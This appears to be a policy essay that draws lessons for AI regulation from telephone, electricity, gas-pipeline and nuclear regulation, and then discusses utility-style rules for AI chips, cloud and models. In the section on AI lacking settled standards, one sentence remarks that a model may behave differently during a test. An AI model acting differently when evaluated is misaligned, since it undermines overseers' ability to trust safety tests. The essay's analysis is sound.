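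AT&T countered that it had been under pressure to replace the old tariff within months, and had feared that writing and enforcing standards for competitors' products would itself raise antitrust problems. It also said that several state regulators had supported the box, and that Litton had failed because of weak products and a bribery scandal. The jury mostly sided with Litton, but the antitrust worry was reasonable, because a dominant company that certifies its competitors' products has a conflict of interest even if it behaves honestly.

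The state regulators had a conflict of interest too. They kept household rates low by letting telephone companies charge businesses more for switchboards and extension telephones, and competition in equipment threatened that subsidy. In April 1973 they published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that it had harmed the quality of service. That count meant little without the failure rate of AT&T's equipment for comparison. History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* reports that five weeks after the study, the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

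Still, one of the devices that AT&T objected to was badly designed and could have caused harm in some circumstances. It was an answering machine that Phonemate, a small manufacturer, wanted to sell, and the FCC had assumed it was harmless because it ran on four batteries. AT&T eventually supplied a protective circuit for Phonemate to build into every machine, which made it easier to argue that manufacturers could put the protection inside their own products.

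### Part 68

In late 1975 the FCC adopted a registration program called Part 68 after its place in the federal rulebook. A manufacturer could register a model by showing that it met the FCC's technical specifications, and telephone companies then had to let customers connect it without AT&T's box. The program's procedures and specifications ran to 112 pages. It first covered household telephones, and the FCC extended it to office switchboards in 1976. Manufacturers who found registration too burdensome could keep using the box.

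The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) lists four harms that the specifications were meant to prevent:

- electrical hazards to telephone workers
- damage to telephone company equipment
- malfunctions in billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the other person on the call.

The last of these does not cover the problem the FCC had found with the Hush-A-Phone. Under Part 68, customers could buy a telephone that sounded terrible, as long as it didn't interfere with anyone else's calls.

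Few people outside the telephone companies knew how equipment interacted with the network, so the FCC took much of its first set of specifications from the companies' internal standards. The rules drew on AT&T's expertise, but AT&T no longer decided whose equipment met them. Its own new models also had to pass, although the FCC exempted almost all of the telephone companies' existing equipment. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the program in court, but the Fourth Circuit upheld it in 1977, describing the challenge as an attempt to preserve the companies' "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers.

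Competitors had begun to enter before Part 68. By July 1978 customers were using about 1.16 million of AT&T's boxes. AT&T's share of office switchboard sales fell from 100% in 1968 to 45% in 1980, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. A market researcher in the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Jolted by Heavy Cost of Boosting Share in High-Tech Markets* estimated it at 19.6% in 1984, before deep price cuts brought it above 24% the next year. These figures don't isolate the effect of the standard, because part of the decline came before it and the 1984 breakup of AT&T may explain some of the rest. *The effects of the Federal Communications Commission Registration Program of 1977* (1985), a thesis at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, found that registration lowered equipment prices and raised output.

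The evidence on harm to the network is less direct. In 1999 the FCC asked telephone companies, manufacturers and testing laboratories whether it still needed the rules. They wanted to keep the technical protections but thought private organizations could largely take over the work. In its *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001), the FCC accepted this and predicted no measurable increase in the possibility of harm. The FCC is very unlikely to have handed over the program if registered telephones had been injuring technicians or disabling exchanges, but a count of incidents would be better evidence. Part 68 was still in force in 2026.

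The specifications were difficult to keep up to date because each change required a formal rulemaking. By 2000, the FCC's rules had fallen behind newer technologies, including broadband over telephone lines, and it was granting waivers for them.

### The breakup and the 1996 Act

Part 68 opened the market for equipment, but long-distance competitors still depended on AT&T's local lines to reach their customers. The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1974, and the two sides settled in January 1982. Under the consent decree, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 and kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses. The local companies, now in seven regional groups, had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not manufacture equipment. Adjusted for inflation, long-distance prices fell by more than 80% between 1984 and 2002, partly because the FCC reduced the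 fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to extend competition to local service. All telephone companies had to interconnect, and the established local ones also had to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. The regional companies could enter long distance and manufacturing once they had opened their local markets. The leasing rules were contentious, and a 2004 study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, blamed them for weakening investment.

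Much of the old system later merged again. SBC, one of the seven original regional companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and today's AT&T includes four of the seven. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes from this history that competition policy needs constant vigilance. It recommends that an expert agency first secure fair access to computing power and AI models, and then oversee safety. The proposal, which is not law as of December 2026, makes access subject to "national security and safety protections". A dominant company could use that exception to exclude rivals, much as AT&T used the dangers of foreign attachments.

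### A test for AI safety rules

The telephone case suggests a test for a safety rule that would keep companies out of the AI market, which is whether a newcomer could read the rule, build a product that complies and prove it without the incumbent's permission. Suppose a developer refuses to connect its model to other companies' software because the software might leak customers' data. A published standard for handling data, which the developer's own software also has to meet, would address the problem. Banning all outside software would address it too, but would also eliminate the competition. License requirements can differ in the same way. A newcomer can meet a requirement to protect its model against theft to a specified level, but not a requirement to have years of experience running frontier models. Critics of AI licensing fear that incumbents will push for requirements that newcomers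 can't meet.

The cost of complying with a safety rule matters as much as the rule's wording. Anyone could use AT&T's box, but its price kept competitors out of the household market. If a mandatory safety evaluation cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would be about four times what DeepSeek reported spending to train V3. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying for the evaluation or by limiting it to the most capable models.

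AI also lacks an equivalent of the Part 68 specifications. Engineers in 1975 could specify the voltage a telephone was allowed to put on a line and measure it in a laboratory. Nobody can yet define a safe model so precisely, because a model's behavior depends on what people ask it to do, and it may behave differently during a test. Without a settled standard, a regulator must rely more on its own judgment, and an incumbent has more opportunity to influence the result.

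The analogy is weakest on the scale and visibility of harm. A faulty telephone might disturb other people's calls or endanger a technician, but the company could usually trace the fault and disconnect the device. A model might help someone design a weapon or break into thousands of computers before anyone noticed, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

A good safety record is therefore less reassuring for AI. If 3,500 devices have operated without incident, a statistician can be 95% confident that the risk per device is below about 0.09%. If ten models have been released without a disaster, the statistician can only be 95% confident that the risk per model is below about 26%. Both results assume that future products will resemble past ones, which is less plausible for AI models because each generation is more capable than the last.

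An AI regulator has a better reason than AT&T had to restrict products that have not yet caused harm, but that reason also applies to the incumbent's products. AT&T's own telephones had been in use for decades, so its ban at least limited the network to familiar equipment. The leading developer's newest model has no such history and may be more dangerous than anything its competitors sell, and excluding those competitors would not make it safer.

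## Electricity: who pays for safety and who enforces it

For about a century, electric and gas monopolies have had to decide how much to spend on preventing accidents while commissions regulated their prices. A bad decision can kill people or black out several states. The commissions can make customers pay for safety work, but they have often been unable to tell whether it was the right work or whether the company did it.

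### How safety spending reaches the bill

A utility's prices include safety spending like any other cost. Pipeline inspectors' wages are an operating cost, while a new valve goes into the rate base and earns shareholders a return. Averch and Johnson (1962) derived the preference for capital now called the Averch-Johnson effect in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*. This preference can lead a company to choose the valve even if inspectors would do the job for less.

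The company in their model maximizes profit but may not earn more than a return s on its capital, which is higher than the rate r at which it can raise money. In choosing between capital and labor, it behaves as if capital cost only

r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the limit on returns does not restrict the company. Since s is greater than r, the expression is less than r whenever the limit restricts the company. The company therefore uses more capital and less labor than the cheapest method requires.

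Suppose a gas utility can reduce a risk equally well with $100 million of remote-controlled valves that last 40 years or with inspectors who cost $6 million a year. At an interest rate of 7%, 40 years of inspectors cost the equivalent of about $80 million today, so they are cheaper. But if the commission allows a return of 9%, shareholders earn $2 million above financing costs in the first year if the utility chooses the valves, and nothing if it chooses the inspectors.

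This bias can sometimes help safety. A utility is more willing to replace a badly corroded pipe under a city if it earns a return on the new one. But the bias is likely to reduce spending on precautions that consist mostly of people's time, such as inspection, training and trimming trees near power lines.

Between price reviews, especially under a price cap, a utility gains by skimping on both capital and wages. Trimming trees every five years instead of every four saves money immediately, but the additional outages may not come until after the next review.

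Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka tested whether this happens in *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution* (2010). They followed 78 American utilities from 1993 to 1999, some under price caps or similar incentive plans and others under traditional regulation. They measured how often the average customer lost power each year and for how many total minutes. Outages lasted significantly longer under incentive plans but were not clearly more frequent. Where the regulator had also set specific quality standards, these offset the increase in duration. One plausible explanation is that the number of outages depends heavily on the design and age of the lines, which change slowly, while how long outages last depends on how many repair crews the company keeps.

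PEG, a consulting firm that advised Ontario's energy regulator, found that American regulators had approved a significant number of plans with penalties for poor service. Data from Italy's largest electricity distributor suggest that companies respond to such incentives. Between 2004 and 2009, changes in the company's rewards and penalties for outages preceded changes in its capital spending, not the other way round.

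A quality standard of this kind works only when failures are frequent enough to measure. Every utility has outages every year, so a regulator can limit the total minutes of outage and fine a company that exceeds the limit. A neglected pipeline may run for 50 years before it explodes, and the company would meet any annual target for explosions until then. For rare disasters, a regulator has to inspect the company's precautions.

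### How reliability rules became binding

For most of the 20th century, no federal agency could make an American utility follow a technical standard for keeping the grid running. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, utilities set up a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write voluntary standards. A utility that ignored a standard faced disapproval from neighboring utilities, since a failure on one company's lines can spread to another's.

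On August 14, 2003, several of FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees the utility had not trimmed and went out of service. Its alarm software had failed, and for more than an hour its operators did not realize anything was wrong. The outages then spread within minutes, cutting power to about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. An American and Canadian task force reported in 2004 that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards. Its first recommendation was that governments make such standards mandatory and penalize violations.

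Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, approves them or sends them back. FERC cannot write a standard itself, but it can order NERC to produce one on a particular subject. NERC and its regional bodies audit power companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum penalty from $1 million per violation per day to more than $1.5 million. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million in a settlement over a 2008 blackout.

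The utilities kept much of their influence, because a new standard normally needs a two-thirds vote of NERC's industry-dominated ballot body before it goes to FERC. This draws on the knowledge of people who run the grid, but it also lets companies vote on their own obligations. The 2005 Act made compliance easier to accept by directing FERC to let transmission companies recover the prudent cost of meeting the standards from customers. Shareholders generally pay the fines, so a company can lose much more by violating a standard than by meeting it.

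North America has not had another cascading blackout as large as the one in 2003, but blackouts on that scale were also rare under voluntary rules, so it is hard to prove that mandatory rules made the grid more reliable. The evidence is clearer for cold-weather protection, which remained voluntary. After a freeze disabled power stations in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting plants against cold, and NERC responded with a guideline that companies could ignore. Many of the same kinds of equipment froze in February 2021. Millions of people lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards six months later.

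Section 215 also leaves much to the states. It covers the high-voltage network and the power stations connected to it, but not local distribution. It does not let NERC or FERC order a company to build new lines or plants. Gas pipelines come under separate federal safety rules, which state commissions often enforce.

### San Bruno

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, burst in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) traced the rupture to a poorly welded section that PG&E had installed in 1956. The flaw would have been visible at the time. A pressure test would probably have revealed it later, but federal and state rules exempted existing pipelines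 from testing. The line had no automatic or remote-controlled valves, and PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas.

Customers had been paying for a safe pipeline, so the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) wanted to know how PG&E had spent their money. The commission's safety staff hired Overland Consulting, whose project manager defended its audit in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012). PG&E answered with testimony from Matthew O'Loughlin of the consulting firm Brattle. Overland and O'Loughlin both compared what the commission had authorized for PG&E's gas transmission and storage business with what the business spent and earned.

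| | Harpster, for the safety staff | O'Loughlin, for PG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Operating spending, 1997–2010 | $40 million below the authorized amount | $19 million above |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $117 million below the authorized amount | $262 million above |
| Average return on shareholders' equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Revenue beyond what the authorized return required, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $479.5 million |

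The experts disagreed mainly because the commission had approved several budgets as parts of broad settlements, without a clear figure for each item. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* maintains that PG&E spent at least what the commission had authorized. But O'Loughlin's figure for operating spending included $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion. Without that money, his figure falls from $19 million above the authorized amount to $3 million below it.

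Even on Harpster's figures, the shortfalls were modest, at about 4% of the authorized operating budget and 7% of the capital budget. The profits are harder to excuse, because both experts agreed that PG&E earned more than 14% on average, when the commission had authorized between 10.6% and 11.4%. More than half of the surplus Harpster calculated came from higher revenue than the commission had expected, so lower maintenance spending does not explain all of it. Still, PG&E clearly could have paid for more safety work without charging customers more.

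In Harpster's account, PG&E put less capital into its pipelines than its regulator had approved, which Averch and Johnson's model would not have predicted. The temptation to underspend when prices are fixed fits better, because PG&E's rates ran for several years at a time and it kept whatever it did not spend. A second audit by the same firm, reported by Claims Journal (2013), found that from 1999 to 2010 PG&E had also failed to spend $50 million it had collected to improve the smaller pipes that bring gas to homes. PG&E disputed some of the findings.

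An Independent Review Panel (2011), which the CPUC appointed to investigate the explosion, placed less weight on total spending. It found that PG&E had in recent years generally spent at least as much capital as it requested, but lacked qualified engineers and a coherent plan for finding dangerous pipe. Only 21% of its pipeline system could accept the devices that travel through a pipe to look for defects. In 2007, PG&E's own risk managers had ranked the safety of its gas and electric systems among the ten worst catastrophic risks facing the company, but the panel found that PG&E had applied little of the resulting advice to its pipelines.

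The panel also asked whether the public proceeding that set PG&E's prices had put any pressure on its safety program. The proceeding was designed to find wasteful spending, and no one had the job of looking for missing precautions. PG&E received about 98% of what it requested for compliance work, and the consumer groups and other parties had only a casual knowledge of what that work was. They knew that PG&E kept a list of its 100 riskiest pipeline segments, but nobody checked which ones it had repaired before the next rate case.

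The CPUC's gas safety section had 18 positions for the whole state. State law required it to inspect more than 3,200 small gas systems, mostly in mobile home parks, at least once every five years. In 2008 these systems took up 43% of its inspection days, while transmission pipelines took up 17%. Customers' fees paid for most of the commission's budget, but the governor's finance director controlled how much it could spend. Staff could penalize a large utility for overcharging customers, but penalizing one for a safety violation required a formal case before the commissioners. The commission had opened only two such cases over gas safety, one of them about San Bruno. IBEW 1245's *NTSB Report on San Bruno Explosion* (2011) quotes the chairman of the federal investigation as saying that regulators had "placed a blind trust in the companies".

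After the explosion, the commission set up a "one-way balancing account" for PG&E's pipeline safety budget, which requires PG&E to return any unspent money to customers. This removes the profit from doing less work than promised. The account does not ensure that the work is useful, and the panel doubted that an accounting device could make up for the distrust between PG&E and the other parties.

Penalizing PG&E raised the question of who would pay. Occupational Health & Safety's *PG&E Fined $1.4 Billion for San Bruno Explosion* (2014) reported that two of the commission's judges had found 3,798 violations and proposed a $1.4 billion penalty, including a $950 million fine payable to the state. In April 2015 the commissioners instead fined PG&E $300 million and ordered it to refund $400 million to gas customers and spend $850 million on pipeline safety without passing the cost on, according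 to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*. About $50 million more went to other safety measures. PG&E had to exclude most of the $850 million from its rate base as capital spending, so shareholders paid for new pipe and earned no return on it. The commission's president, Michael Picker, argued that a larger fine would have raised customers' costs, Insurance Journal (2015) reported. Two commissioners, one of them Picker's predecessor, had withdrawn from the case after the release of emails in which PG&E asked for different judges in a rate proceeding.

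Picker doubted that even this penalty would be enough. He said PG&E, which earned $1.6 billion in 2014, was big enough to shrug off financial penalties (Knickmeyer, 2015, *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion for deadly gas pipeline blast*). Later in 2015, the California Public Utilities Commission opened an inquiry into PG&E's safety culture because accidents kept happening. In 2018, a worn PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The state could hardly revoke PG&E's permission to operate, because millions of people had no other supplier.

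### Nuclear plants and the federal license

State commissions decide what a utility may charge for nuclear power, but the federal government decides whether the reactor may run. Congress gave that job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974, when it split up an older agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Rothwell (1992) writes in *Can Nuclear Power Compete* that a fast-changing industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the NRC's staff in its early years. The worst accident was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979.

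An NRC operating license runs for up to 40 years, and the owner can apply to renew it. The license includes technical specifications, such as which pumps must work and how long the reactor may run if one does not. If the pump is not fixed in that time, the operator must shut the reactor down. The license terms and the NRC's powers over the owner do not depend on the price of electricity. The NRC can fine the owner, or change, suspend or revoke the license, and it must consent before a new owner can take over.

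The NRC also normally stations at least two of its own employees at each plant site as resident inspectors. They have free access to the plant, and they walk through it, watch the control room and read maintenance records. The NRC rotates them to other sites after several years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. California's 18 gas safety officials, by contrast, were responsible for thousands of separate systems.

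Peer review is a third layer. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to examine each plant. INPO shares its confidential grades with the company's chief executive, and the industry's mutual insurer has considered them when setting premiums. The companies had a selfish reason to cooperate, because a serious accident at one plant could lead the public to demand that all of them close. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's top executives left.

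These layers can still fail. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks in equipment on top of the reactor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant run by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. NRC staff wanted it shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely out of concern about the owner's finances.

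### Plants that left price regulation

Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which sold power at wholesale market prices. Some officials feared that profit-seeking companies would neglect safety, while others expected them to manage the reactors more competently. The sales allowed a test of these predictions because all reactors remained subject to NRC licensing and INPO reviews, but only some left price regulation.

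Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare plants that were sold with plants that were not. If incidents fell from ten a year to six at sold plants, and from ten to eight at the others over the same period, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of two a year. This comparison removes the effects of industry-wide improvements and of fixed differences between the groups. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious NRC enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure.

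Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In a 2014 article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she wrote slightly more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. The plants also produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that operating performance rose by about 10% at plants that left price regulation, mostly because they spent less time shut down. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) links such results to regulated owners' weak incentives, since their profit depends on their capital and not on how well they run it.

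A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $50 per megawatt-hour, an independent owner loses $1.2 million of revenue for each day it is shut. Under price regulation, customers often paid for the replacement power. An owner whose prices are not regulated therefore has a strong reason to prevent faults that might shut the plant down. But the lost revenue is also a reason to postpone an inspection, as at Davis-Besse, and only a regulator with power over the license can stop the owner from doing so.

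The study has limits as a test of price regulation. Many of the buyers already ran several reactors and could move good managers and methods between them, so some of the improvement may be due to consolidation. States did not choose at random which plants would leave regulation, although they acted mainly because electricity was expensive. Small incidents are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a meltdown, and meltdowns are too rare to compare between the groups. Hausman also notes that the plants are aging and some may have trouble making a profit, which could change their owners' incentives.

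The most important limit of Hausman's results is that every plant still operated under a license. The results suggest that price regulation added little or nothing to safety where a plant already had a strict safety regulator, but they do not show how the new owners would have behaved without one.

### Paying for plants that never run

Price regulation can also affect safety through its treatment of failed investments. Many states let a utility earn a return only on property that is "used and useful" to the public. Under a prudence rule, which is more lenient, regulators judge whether an investment was reasonable when the company made it, so customers can pay for a power station that never produced electricity.

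Pennsylvania's dispute over the two rules reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). Several utilities had agreed in 1967 to build seven large nuclear units. They canceled four in 1980, after the oil embargo and Three Mile Island had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. Duquesne had spent $34.7 million on the canceled plants, and a second company, Penn Power, had spent $9.6 million. The state commission found every decision prudent, including the cancellation. It let each company recover its loss from customers over ten years, but without a return on the unpaid balance.

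A new state law then barred electric utilities from charging for a facility until it was used and useful. Pennsylvania's highest court read the law to forbid the installments too, and the companies argued that the state had taken their property without compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument, applying the principle from *Hope* that the overall result of a rate order matters, not the method. Duquesne's loss was about 1.9% of its rate base, and excluding that amount reduced the company's yearly revenue by only 0.4%. It could still earn 16.14% on common equity. But the Court warned that a state could face serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors bore the losses from bad investments but never kept the gains from good ones.

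The ruling permits but doesn't require states to make owners bear such losses. In 1985, too late to affect the case, Pennsylvania's legislature again allowed its commission to let companies recover prudent spending on canceled plants. A lawyer for consumer groups told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the decision could spare customers in New York and New England the full cost of idle reactors on Long Island and in New Hampshire.

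The cost-recovery rule affects safety because it changes how much an owner loses by abandoning a plant. Suppose a utility has spent $3 billion on an almost finished reactor and finds welds that may be faulty. Under a strict used-and-useful rule, it recovers nothing if it abandons the plant, but earns a return on the whole sum for decades if the plant runs. The utility therefore has a strong reason to argue that the welds are good enough. A prudence rule makes it easier to abandon the plant, but also makes the company less careful about which projects it takes on.

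Pennsylvania's installments were a compromise between the two. Discounted at Duquesne's allowed overall return of 11.64%, ten yearly payments of $3.47 million were worth about $20 million at the outset, so customers would have borne a little under 60% of the loss and shareholders the rest. The state had earlier treated the contaminated reactor at Three Mile Island the same way.

A separate safety license limits the damage from either rule. In 1982 the NRC halted construction of the nearly complete Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio because of quality-control failures, and its owners eventually turned it into a coal plant. A price commission could not have kept the reactor from starting, though it might have refused to let the owners charge customers for bad welds.

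### Whether utility status makes a company safer

Utility status can provide steady money for safety. It also gives officials access to a company's accounts, which Overland needed to compare what PG&E collected with what it spent. California has used this power more since San Bruno. As the California Public Utilities Commission's *PG&E Spending Accountability Report* describes, staff must now report how each large energy utility spent the safety money from its last rate case, so that the parties to the next case can ask about it.

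A regulator cannot find a bad weld by approving funds or checking accounts. PG&E had a regulated monopoly, a legal duty to provide safe service and a regulator that approved nearly everything it requested for compliance, but it did not know what kind of pipe lay under San Bruno. Nuclear plants did better under a license with detailed conditions and inspectors on site, and Hausman found no sign that they also needed price regulation.

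The two cases also suggest that safety should be regulated by a different agency from the one that sets prices. The review panel found that ambitious CPUC employees sought promotion in policy work, and that commissioners paid little attention to safety unless a problem reached them. In July 2021 California moved the commission's wildfire safety division into a separate agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (2021). Separation has a drawback, because one agency can then order work that the other is reluctant to charge customers for. It also does not guarantee independence, as the NRC's delay at Davis-Besse showed.

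Engineers knew how to deal with the hazards posed by FirstEnergy's trees and PG&E's pipes. A commission that regulated an AI developer's prices could demand the same kind of accounts, but would be much less certain which precautions the money should buy.

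## Utility rules for chips, cloud and models

Narechania and Sitaraman's 2024 article is the most detailed proposal to apply utility law to AI. They worry mainly that a few suppliers of chips, computing power and models could exploit or shut out the many businesses that depend on them. Safety is a minor part of the proposal. They left open whether it should be carried out through a new statute, agency rules or the courts. As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted it.

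### Who depends on whom

Each layer of the industry buys from the layer below. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for graphics chips used in AI. TSMC needed machines that cost up to $200 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

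The model layer includes training data and the ways other businesses access the finished model. Some developers publish open-weight models on a public website, or hub. Others offer access only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can cut off a customer's API access.

Suppliers in this position can overcharge. Narechania and Sitaraman cite margins of about 30% on cloud services. At that margin, a start-up that spends $10 million a year on cloud computing would pay $3 million above cost, although some of that must go to the investors who financed the data centers. Customers stay because leaving is difficult. They may have signed contracts for several years, their engineers know one company's system, and the cloud company may charge a fee to move data out.

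A supplier can also compete unfairly with its own customers. It might give its own application a lower price or earlier access to a better model, or it might copy a customer's product, as several software companies have accused Amazon's cloud business of doing. Investors may then avoid any market that a dominant platform could enter. Venture capitalists call such a market a "kill zone".

Concentration also creates single points of failure. An attack on one cloud company, or a simple mistake there, can stop dozens of AI applications at once. If hospitals all relied on one diagnostic model, a flaw in its training could cause the same misdiagnosis at all of them.

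Most of the actual misconduct that Narechania and Sitaraman describe involves chips, cloud services or older internet platforms. They mostly describe what model developers could do. The evidence for acting now is therefore stronger for chips and cloud services than for models.

### Why they prefer rules to antitrust suits

Antitrust suits take years, and each one covers only the company being sued. The government's case against AT&T began in 1974 and broke up the company in 1984, which is longer than the transformer has existed.

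The U.S. Supreme Court has also made such cases hard to win. A company that accuses a rival of selling below cost to drive it out of the market must show that the rival is likely to recover its losses later. In 2004 the Court declined to say whether antitrust law requires the owner of an essential facility, one that competitors need and cannot duplicate, to share it.

A 2009 Supreme Court decision made it harder to challenge a price squeeze, in which a supplier charges its competitors so much that they cannot match its retail price without losing money. Suppose a developer charges application companies $10 a month per customer for access to its model and sells its own application for $12. Each application also costs $4 a month per customer to run, apart from the model. A competitor that matches the $12 price loses $2 a month on every customer. AT&T's competitors in internet service said it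 had squeezed them in this way. The Court ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all, and so no duty to offer them terms on which they could compete.

Some economists doubt that a monopolist gains from a squeeze. If answering queries costs the developer $3 a month per customer, it earns $5 on its own application. It could earn the same $5 by charging the competitor $8 for access, which would let the competitor break even. The developer gains from the squeeze only if it fears that the competitor will later hurt it, for example by moving its customers to another developer's model. Narechania and Sitaraman think such motives are plausible in AI.

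Their answer is to write rules before harm occurs and have an expert agency enforce them. Waiting is also risky because of the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, regulators know too little about a technology to control it, and by the time they know enough, the industry is too powerful to regulate. They also argue that models may change quickly but the structure of the industry does not. This argument is more convincing for chips and cloud than for models, where the leading developer has changed several times.

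### The tools

Narechania and Sitaraman match each tool to particular layers.

| Tool | Where it would apply | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Between cloud companies and the layers above them | Favoring one's own models and applications |
| Non-discrimination and published prices | Chips while they are scarce, cloud, data, models and APIs | Refusals to sell, secret discounts and early access for favored customers |
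| Rate regulation | Any dominant supplier, as a supplement to access rules | Excessive prices |
| Interoperability | Cloud services, APIs and training | The difficulty of switching suppliers, and data advantages |
| Public options | Cloud and data | High prices and dependence on a few companies |
| Cooperative governance | Cloud and models | Profits and control in few hands |
| Industrial policy | Chips | Shortages and reliance on one supplier |

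Narechania and Sitaraman model structural separation on a 1906 law that barred railroads from carrying most goods they had an interest in. A similar rule for AI would make Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between selling computing power and selling the products that run on it. Such a ban is fairly easy to enforce because an agency only has to find out what a company owns. Narechania and Sitaraman would not yet separate chips from cloud, because companies may get better performance by designing the two together.

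A strict separation between cloud companies and model developers could make cloud companies more neutral, but it could also leave fewer developers able to afford frontier models, because cloud companies fund much of the competition among models. Google develops frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have supplied OpenAI and Anthropic with large amounts of computing power free or at steep discounts, according to Tech Policy Press.

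Separation alone would let a cloud company pick its customers, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add published prices and a non-discrimination duty. Violations of that duty are harder to find than violations of a separation rule, because an agency has to examine how the company treats each customer, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

They say little about how an agency would set rates, which would be difficult for equipment that becomes obsolete so quickly. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and the commission lets it recover the cost evenly over five years. If better chips make them worthless after three, the company still has $4 billion to recover. The commission would have to let it charge customers for useless equipment or make shareholders absorb the loss, the same choice Pennsylvania faced over its canceled nuclear plants.

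Interoperability rules make it easier to switch providers, just as letting telephone customers keep their numbers makes it easier to change phone companies. If every developer used a common API, an application company could move from OpenAI's model to Google's without rewriting its software.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train a shared model through federated learning. Each company trains a copy on its own data, which never leaves its computers, and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A coordinator combines the changes and distributes the improved model to everyone, so no company gains an exclusive advantage from its customers' data. But that advantage matters less than it did in 2024 if Goldstein and Salib are right that developers now rely mainly on reinforcement learning. Any dangerous ability the shared model acquired would also spread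 to every participant.

A public option is a government service that competes with private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman want a public cloud, and warn that a proposed national research resource might just rent computing power from the three dominant companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* extends the idea to models, which public institutions would develop and run as a baseline that private companies have to match. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government developer would add much, because it would have to bid for the same scarce chips and engineers, and Meta has reportedly offered engineers pay packages of $100 million. Goldstein and Salib would support a government project whose goal private companies are unlikely to pursue.

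In a cooperative, the customers own the company. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine universities, nonprofits and government jointly owning a research cloud, or people earning a stake in a model by contributing data. Goldstein and Salib object that frontier developers have no profits to share because they spend much more than they earn on research. That is a fair objection to profit-sharing, but owners can vote on how a company behaves even when it makes no profit.

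### Which layer should be the utility

Later writers have mostly focused on a single layer. In September 2025 Tech Policy Press published an argument for regulating the cloud, with state utility commissions enforcing transparent prices, non-discrimination and interoperability. Computing power suits this treatment because it is easy to measure and should be much the same for every customer. Several states have tried to classify Google's search engine and social media sites as common carriers, companies that must carry anyone's goods or messages, but those attempts ran into legal trouble because such services tailor what they show to each user.

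A model falls somewhere between the two. Developers already charge by the token, but answers vary with the request and the model. It would be easier for a commission to check whether customers pay the same price than whether they receive the same quality. State commissions are also poorly suited to regulating the cloud, because a customer in one state may be using a data center in another. Congress put a federal agency in charge of regulating interstate telephone service.

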